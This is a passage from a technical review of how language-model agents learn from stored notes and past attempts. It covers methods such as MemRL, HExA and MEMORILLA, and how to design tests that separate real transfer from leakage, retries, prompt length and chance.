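In the last row, training also rewards the model for correctly judging whether it succeeded. This trains the writer only indirectly, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the lesson helps later. The two writers also reflect on different information, since the untrained one sees the true outcome and a contrasting attempt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained writer raised WebShop success from 71.9% to 80.5% but lowered Sokoban success from 39.1% to 24.5%. The case for training the writer separately is therefore weak.

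The model's weights seem to have absorbed much of the lessons' content during training. Removing the memory bank after training lowered first-try success on WebShop from 82.3% to 77.1%, still about ten points above plain GRPO. Within three tries, the agent solved 99.0% of tasks with or without the bank.

Plain GRPO reached 97.1% within three tries, which makes memory look much less important for retries. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a smaller model trained with GRPO improved only from 72.9% to 73.0% over three tries at WebShop. The set-ups differ in more than model size, but the contrast shows that the apparent value of notes depends heavily on whether the comparison agent varies its attempts.

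### Training the picker

A system can also learn which notes to retrieve while leaving the model alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, give each memory entry a usefulness value $Q$. The lookup first finds entries whose questions are similar enough to the new one, then ranks them by similarity and $Q$ with equal weight. After the task, the system updates every entry that was in the prompt:

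$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.3\,(r - Q),$$

where $r$ is the reward. An entry starts at 0, rises to 0.3 after one success and to 0.51 after a second. If a failure counts as −1, one failure then drops it to about 0.06. Recent results therefore count most, unlike in XferAgent's record, which gives all past tasks the same weight.

MemRL tested agents on new tasks from four benchmarks, covering programming, operating systems, databases and ALFWorld. The agents averaged 70.9% without memory, 76.5% when they retrieved entries by similarity alone and 79.4% with MemRL. Similarity retrieval provided most of the gain, and MemRL's learned values added 2 to 3 points on each benchmark.

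In another test, agents made ten passes over the same tasks. MemRL solved 79.8% at least once, compared with 74.3% for ten blind attempts. An agent that could use only feedback from its own attempts at the same task solved 76.1%.

MemRL's advantage over same-task feedback disappeared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions with little in common, where MemRL solved 60.6% and same-task feedback solved 61.0%. The researchers attribute the gain from memory there to memorising solutions to particular questions. They also gave Gemini 3 Pro's memory bank to Qwen3-235B, whose score on the exam rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. The bank came from the same questions, so this result is little evidence of how well experience transfers to new ones.

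*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) compares MemRL with its own system, HExA, in which a language model turns an agent's experiments into a list of skills and common mistakes. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to drop a ball onto a simulated catapult so that another ball landed in a basket. It solved 62.9% of the puzzles when it retrieved past attempts by similarity alone, 49% with MemRL and 82.7% with HExA. Across ten other combinations of task and model, MemRL beat retrieval by similarity alone in four and did worse than no memory in two.

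Less practice could explain some of the difference, because a usefulness value means little until agents have used the entry several times. MemRL's own experiments made ten passes over 500 to 3,553 tasks. MemRL also warns that very weak models succeed too rarely for the values to become reliable. For example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered about 4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

A picker may also keep choosing the same few entries. RetroAgent tested several lookup rules on WebShop. Success was 70.1% with similarity alone and 69.5% with similarity and past usefulness. Adding a bonus for seldom-used lessons, which MemRL lacks, raised success to 78.6%. Results with the first two rules varied widely between runs, but the improvement suggests that a learned value works better when the system keeps trying other entries.

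### Training a memory that isn't text

*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) combines the picker and writer in one trained module. An embedding model converts each completed turn of a game into a vector. The module then condenses these vectors into eight new ones, which go before the text in the agent's input. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, stays frozen.

In TextWorld, a set of text games, the agent explores up to 65 rooms and has 50 turns to complete a goal. Its average success rate was 0.186 with the plain text history. Adding an untrained memory module lowered the rate to 0.153, while a module trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 0.242. With the trained module, the agent spent less time wandering between rooms it had already explored. The share of games that ended because the history had become too long fell from 71% to 58%.

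The untrained module had random weights, so its eight vectors were essentially noise. Its low score shows that this kind of memory needs training, but a frozen model can still read notes in ordinary language. The memory also contained earlier turns of the same game, so the experiment doesn't show whether the module could carry lessons from one attempt to another.

### When training seems necessary

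Strong frozen models can gain a great deal from written notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of the catapult puzzles when it could experiment but had no memory, and 82.7% with HExA's skills. So a model doesn't always have to be trained to use its past experience.

Training seems most necessary for small models that can't yet use what they retrieve. Gemma 3 4B gained little from expert attempts at ALFWorld's hard tasks until it was trained to read such attempts, and Reflexion barely helped the untrained Qwen3 4B. Size isn't the only factor, however. Qwen2.5 7B solved 70.5% of the same hard tasks with retrieval alone, far more than with training alone.

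A small model can also improve faster with notes than with training. Chandra and colleagues compared HExA's skills with GRPO training for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two kinds of physics puzzle. After the same amount of practice, the model solved 23.3% of the first kind with skills and 20% with GRPO, and 12.0% of the second kind with skills and 6% with GRPO. GRPO needed 3.2 times as much practice to catch up on the first kind and 1.5 times as much on the second.

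For long tasks, limited evidence favors training. On ScienceWorld's hard tasks, all four models stayed below 20% with retrieval alone, and training with retrieval raised three of them to between 30% and 42%. Training also helped on TextWorld, although the agent still failed about three-quarters of its games. Neither experiment varied task length while keeping difficulty the same, so length may not be the reason training helped.

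There is even less evidence about large models. The largest model in these training experiments was GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion weights, and none of the researchers compared trained and untrained readers among the strongest current models. A strong model may already have most of the reading skill that Gemma had to learn, or it may still benefit from training.

These training methods also leave a gap for open-ended work, because the models were trained on games, simulated shops and household tasks, where software can check success. For a question like the one about Northwick's air, a trainer would first need a reliable way to score the answer. Otherwise, training on a flawed judge's scores could teach the reader to follow bad notes and the writer to produce more of them.

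## How can a test show that memory made the difference?

An agent with notes may score higher because it learned something useful from them, or because it had already seen the test questions, had an extra attempt or used more computing power. Comparing one run with memory to one without can't separate these explanations.

### What can distort the comparison

The most serious problem is leakage between retries and transfer. If a memory bank meant for notes on similar questions also contains the test question, a transfer test becomes a retry test. In the main experiments of *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), agents built their memory from a set of tasks and then attempted the same tasks again. Only a separate experiment, which used different tasks for building and testing the memory, measures transfer.

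Memory of a near-copy of a question can reveal the answer as much as memory of the question itself. Chandra and colleagues tested HExA in simulated worlds where an agent had to discover a hidden physical law. In one world, HExA raised the score for explaining the law from 0.580 to 0.916 on 15 held-out trials. However, these trials differed from the practice trials only in measurement noise, so a stored skill could contain the law itself, which makes the result closer to a retry than to transfer. Chandra and colleagues also tested HExA in a world that its memory had never covered.

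Similarity scores don't reliably identify near-copies. In the same paper's physics puzzles, descriptions of different layouts had a cosine similarity of about 0.9994 because little changed except the coordinates. Yet a placement that worked in one layout could fail in another. A better check is whether an answer to one question would also answer the other.

Repeated passes over one set of tasks are also retries, so MemRL's ten passes needed to be compared with ten blind attempts. *EvoWeave* (2026) describes a stricter set-up in which agents start with an empty memory, attempt each task only once and never see the correct answers. Every method also gets the tasks in the same order, which makes the comparison fair but can't show whether another order would change the ranking.

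In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran each memory method on the same tasks in three orders. With GPT-5.4 on 50 telecom support tasks, the memory system A-Mem averaged 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 36.2 points across the three runs. Sampling noise on 50 tasks would give a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so the task order, or what the agent stored early on, probably mattered.

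An unusually good run without notes can also make memory look worse than it is. Yan and colleagues report no spread for the agent without memory, and its scores seem to come from a single run. If so, a lucky or unlucky run would shift the apparent gain of all five memory systems they tested.

Memory also changes how much computing an agent uses. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) compares a memory system with best-of-N, in which an agent makes several attempts and keeps one. Best-of-N used 8.2 to 10.0 million tokens and the memory system used 2.9 to 4.8 million, but best-of-N scored lower on average in all four combinations of agent and model. Extra computing during the test therefore doesn't explain the memory system's lead, although these counts leave out the tokens used to build the memory.

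Chandra and colleagues count the tokens HExA used to build its skills. On the catapult puzzles, these made up 4.9 million of its 8.6 million tokens. An agent without memory used 5.7 million tokens but solved far fewer puzzles, so it averaged 1.03 million tokens per solved puzzle, compared with 0.21 million for HExA.

The grader can distort the result as well, since notes that share its criteria may teach an agent what earns points.

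### Five runs of the same question

A better test runs every question under five conditions. The agent first attempts each question without notes, then starts again from the same point four times, with only the material in its prompt changing.

| Condition | What the agent reads besides the question | Example for the Eastmere question |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | Nothing | The first, faulty attempt |
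| Blind second try | Nothing | A fresh attempt |
| Same-question notes | Notes from its first attempt | "Find injury counts for neighbouring towns." |
| Similar-question notes | Notes from other questions | Advice from the Northwick question about comparing places |
| Irrelevant notes | Unrelated notes of equal length | Instructions for booking a train |

Each comparison then answers a different question.

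| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No notes and blind second try | How many results change by chance, and how much an extra attempt is worth |
| Blind second try and same-question notes | The value of notes on a retry |
| Blind second try and similar-question notes | The value of transfer |
| Blind second try and irrelevant notes | The effect of a longer prompt |
| Irrelevant notes and similar-question notes | The value of relevant content when length is equal |
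| Similar-question notes and same-question notes | The value of details specific to the question |

All five runs need the same model, tools, step limit and grader. The bank of similar questions must exclude the test question and its near-copies, and it must stay unchanged during the test. The notes on the first attempt should use only the feedback an agent would get in practice.

The agent should retry questions it answered correctly as well as those it got wrong. Otherwise, the test can't detect notes that turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the finished system will retry only after failures, researchers can report the results for initially wrong answers separately.

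Irrelevant notes can do harm. Chandra and colleagues replaced the skills HExA had learned for one physics puzzle with skills from another, but kept the original records of mistakes. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Puzzle | No notes | Correct skills | Skills from another puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Body Problem | 12.0% | 50.0% | 9.3% |
| Down to Earth | 63.3% | 76.9% | 27.9% |

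On Down to Earth, the correct skills beat the wrong ones by 49 points but beat an empty prompt by only 14, so most of the 49-point gap came from the wrong skills hurting performance. A test therefore needs both the blind run and the irrelevant notes. The notes should also be text the agent won't mistake for advice about its task, so that the comparison measures the effect of length alone.

### Comparing raw and summarised notes

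Length can also distort a comparison between two kinds of memory. If raw attempts fill 10,000 tokens and summaries fill 500, a difference in scores could come from either the form or the length.

Chandra and colleagues controlled for part of this difference when they compared HExA with two earlier kinds of memory. Episodic RAG gives the agent raw past attempts. MemRL adds a written summary to each attempt, a short procedure after a success or a reflection after a failure. For both systems, the researchers kept only the last 12 steps of each attempt and shortened each tool result to 600 characters.

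| Puzzle and memory | Success | Tokens added per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Catapult, Episodic RAG | 62.9% | 6,513 |
| Catapult, MemRL | 49.0% | 10,149 |
| Catapult, HExA | 82.7% | 2,392 |
| Pass the Parcel, Episodic RAG | 60.0% | 5,735 |
| Pass the Parcel, MemRL | 46.0% | 10,023 |
| Pass the Parcel, HExA | 96.0% | 2,631 |

Raw attempts beat attempts with summaries by about 14 points on both puzzles, but the summaries may not be the reason, because the two methods also retrieve differently. MemRL retrieves up to three entries and ranks them partly by past results. Episodic RAG normally retrieves one success and one failure, both by similarity. The limit makes each stored attempt the same length, but the methods still differ in total length and in which attempts they choose.

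The 12-step limit may also have handicapped both systems. An agent could take up to 25 steps, so the record of a failed attempt that used all 25 lost its first 13. HExA's lead therefore doesn't show that it would beat the same systems if they had complete records of past attempts. A longer prompt can't explain the lead, though, because HExA added the least text.

### What a net score hides

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks without notes and 63 with them. The notes could have turned three failures into successes, or turned 12 failures into successes and nine successes into failures. Both give a gain of 3 points.

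A sign test looks only at the 21 tasks whose result changed. If notes made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 9 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{21}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{21} \approx 0.66.$$

Chance alone would therefore produce a split this uneven about two-thirds of the time. With 21 changed tasks, $p$ would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the split reached 16 to 5, a net gain of 11 points.

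The notes may not have caused all nine breaks either. If a blind second try also breaks about nine tasks, the notes may have done no extra harm. Such breaks can happen without notes. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved.

Repeating each task helps separate chance from real effects, but repeated answers to one question aren't independent. Chandra and colleagues report that HExA raised average accuracy on 100 matchstick arithmetic puzzles from 73.7% to 78.7% over three runs, with a $p$-value of 0.0081. A five-puzzle gain on a single set of 100 puzzles couldn't produce a value this low. Even if HExA corrected five wrong answers and lost no right ones, the $p$-value would be 0.0625. The reported value matches 22 answers corrected and 7 lost among 300 results, so the researchers probably pooled the three runs. Treating those results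 as 300 separate puzzles makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Memory can also do most of its harm on one kind of task. *ExpHarness* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested ExpeL's memory with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ten benchmarks. The average score barely changed, but one benchmark score rose and another fell, each by 20 points or more.

| Benchmark | No memory | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|
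| School mathematics with altered details (GSM-Symbolic) | 60.4% | 80.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 37.6% | 23.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 43.6% | 20.5% |
| Weighted average of all ten | 51.9% | 51.5% |

Feng and colleagues also build this comparison into their system. During training, the system runs each task with and without retrieved notes, and rewards the picker partly for the difference in results. A single pair of runs is a noisy measure, but the noise should matter less over many tasks.

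### Scoring the agent while it learns

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the EvoPathBench benchmark to track an agent's progress as it learns, whereas most tests score an agent only once it has finished learning. The agent trades in a simulated market for five episodes and can update its notes after each. Before the first episode and after each update, the researchers freeze a copy of the notes and test the agent with that copy on separate episodes. The score is the agent's return on its starting wealth, minus penalties for breaking limits or taking large losses.

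A test can compare the agent with one that never updates its notes, and then with itself when its notes are switched off. The second comparison shows whether the notes caused any gain.

Besides final performance, the benchmark measures whether an agent can apply a lesson to new episodes, retain it while learning unrelated tasks, and revise it when the market's behaviour reverses. In the retention test, the agent learns one kind of market for two episodes, then learns three others, and finally retakes a test it took after the second episode.

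Lin and colleagues also compared two rules for writing memory, one that lets the agent adopt a trading rule after a single episode and one that requires support from two episodes. In the table, positive numbers are better.

| Measure | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes in familiar conditions, compared with no updates | −0.460 | −0.036 |
| New episodes in changed conditions, compared with no updates | −0.166 | +0.062 |
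| Effect of having the notes switched on | −0.208 | +0.127 |
| Improvement after two episodes of a reversed market | +0.716 | −0.180 |

Waiting for a second episode removed most of the harm but brought little benefit. It also seemed to slow revision. This is unsurprising, since the agent saw only two episodes after the reversal and couldn't adopt a new rule until after the second unless it explicitly cancelled the old one. None of the revision results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so they don't show that the one-episode rule adapts better.

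The checkpoints also show that most of the agent's improvement was recovery from a bad start. Before it saw any evidence of the reversal, it scored 0.628 below an agent that made no updates. After two episodes, it scored 0.088 above that agent.

Final scores did not show other changes either. SkillBoost drafts several versions of its instructions and rejects those that worsen results on too many earlier cases. After one episode of the reversed market, it scored 0.383 above the agent without updates. After the second, its advantage had fallen to 0.001, so the final score alone would make it look as if it had never adapted.

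An average can also hide rare but severe losses. SkillOpt, which saves an edit only if it improves the average score on practice cases, got worse on 20.8% of retention tests. The agent without updates got worse on 23.6%, even though it had no saved notes that could have caused the drop. But in the worst tenth of cases, SkillOpt's score fell by an average of 12.7, compared with 7.5 for the agent without updates.

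Changing only the order of the five learning episodes could reverse the methods' ranking. When the order was reversed, SkillOpt went from a gain of 5.6 to a loss of 3.9, and SkillBoost went from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 5.9. In a third order, the two-episode memory ranked first. The test was small, with ten chances to update per method and order, but it shows why one fixed sequence isn't enough to rank the methods.

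### Benchmarks built on a stream of tasks

Most benchmarks that test learning from a series of tasks measure transfer. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses related tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. Supplying past attempts brought limited gains because much of the material was irrelevant and prompts could hold only so much text.

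Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, turn ten existing datasets of academic questions, tool use and text-based environments into streams of tasks. The agent learns whether each answer was correct before moving on to the next task. On the single-answer datasets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.54 without memory, 0.59 with simple retrieval of similar past tasks, and 0.48 with Agent Workflow Memory, a more complex method.

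*EvoMemBench* (2026) includes transfer tests for tool use, web search and household tasks, and keeps a separate memory for each group of tasks. AgentStream also mixes different kinds of tasks. Yan and colleagues tested agents on six benchmarks in three ways: each benchmark with its own memory, one after another with a shared memory, and shuffled together.

ACE, which keeps its lessons in one long playbook, gained 2.28 points on average with a separate memory for each benchmark but lost 1.26 when the benchmarks were shuffled together. ReasoningBank, which retrieves lessons for each task, gained 0.78 points with separate memories and 1.79 when the benchmarks were shuffled. So a method that works well on one kind of task may do worse when its memory must cover several. Across all methods, 11 of 45 runs with separate memories and 17 of 45 shuffled runs scored below the agent without memory.

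*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers both same-task retries and transfer between tasks, using long AI research tasks. In the retry setting, it tests whether experience from earlier work improves the agent's next version. Some notes preserved progress that a fresh agent would struggle to repeat, while others kept the agent on an approach it should have abandoned. For transfer, it reports both the average and the best of three runs, which helps distinguish more consistent work from a higher best result.

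*Memory Tax* (2026) builds memory on practice tasks and freezes it before testing transfer to new ones. Several memory methods did worse on tool-use tasks than retrieving similar past attempts, although extracted lessons could do better on web tasks. A test of a new method therefore needs both plain retrieval and no memory as baselines, because beating an agent without memory shows only that past experience helped, not that a more elaborate way of storing it was worthwhile.
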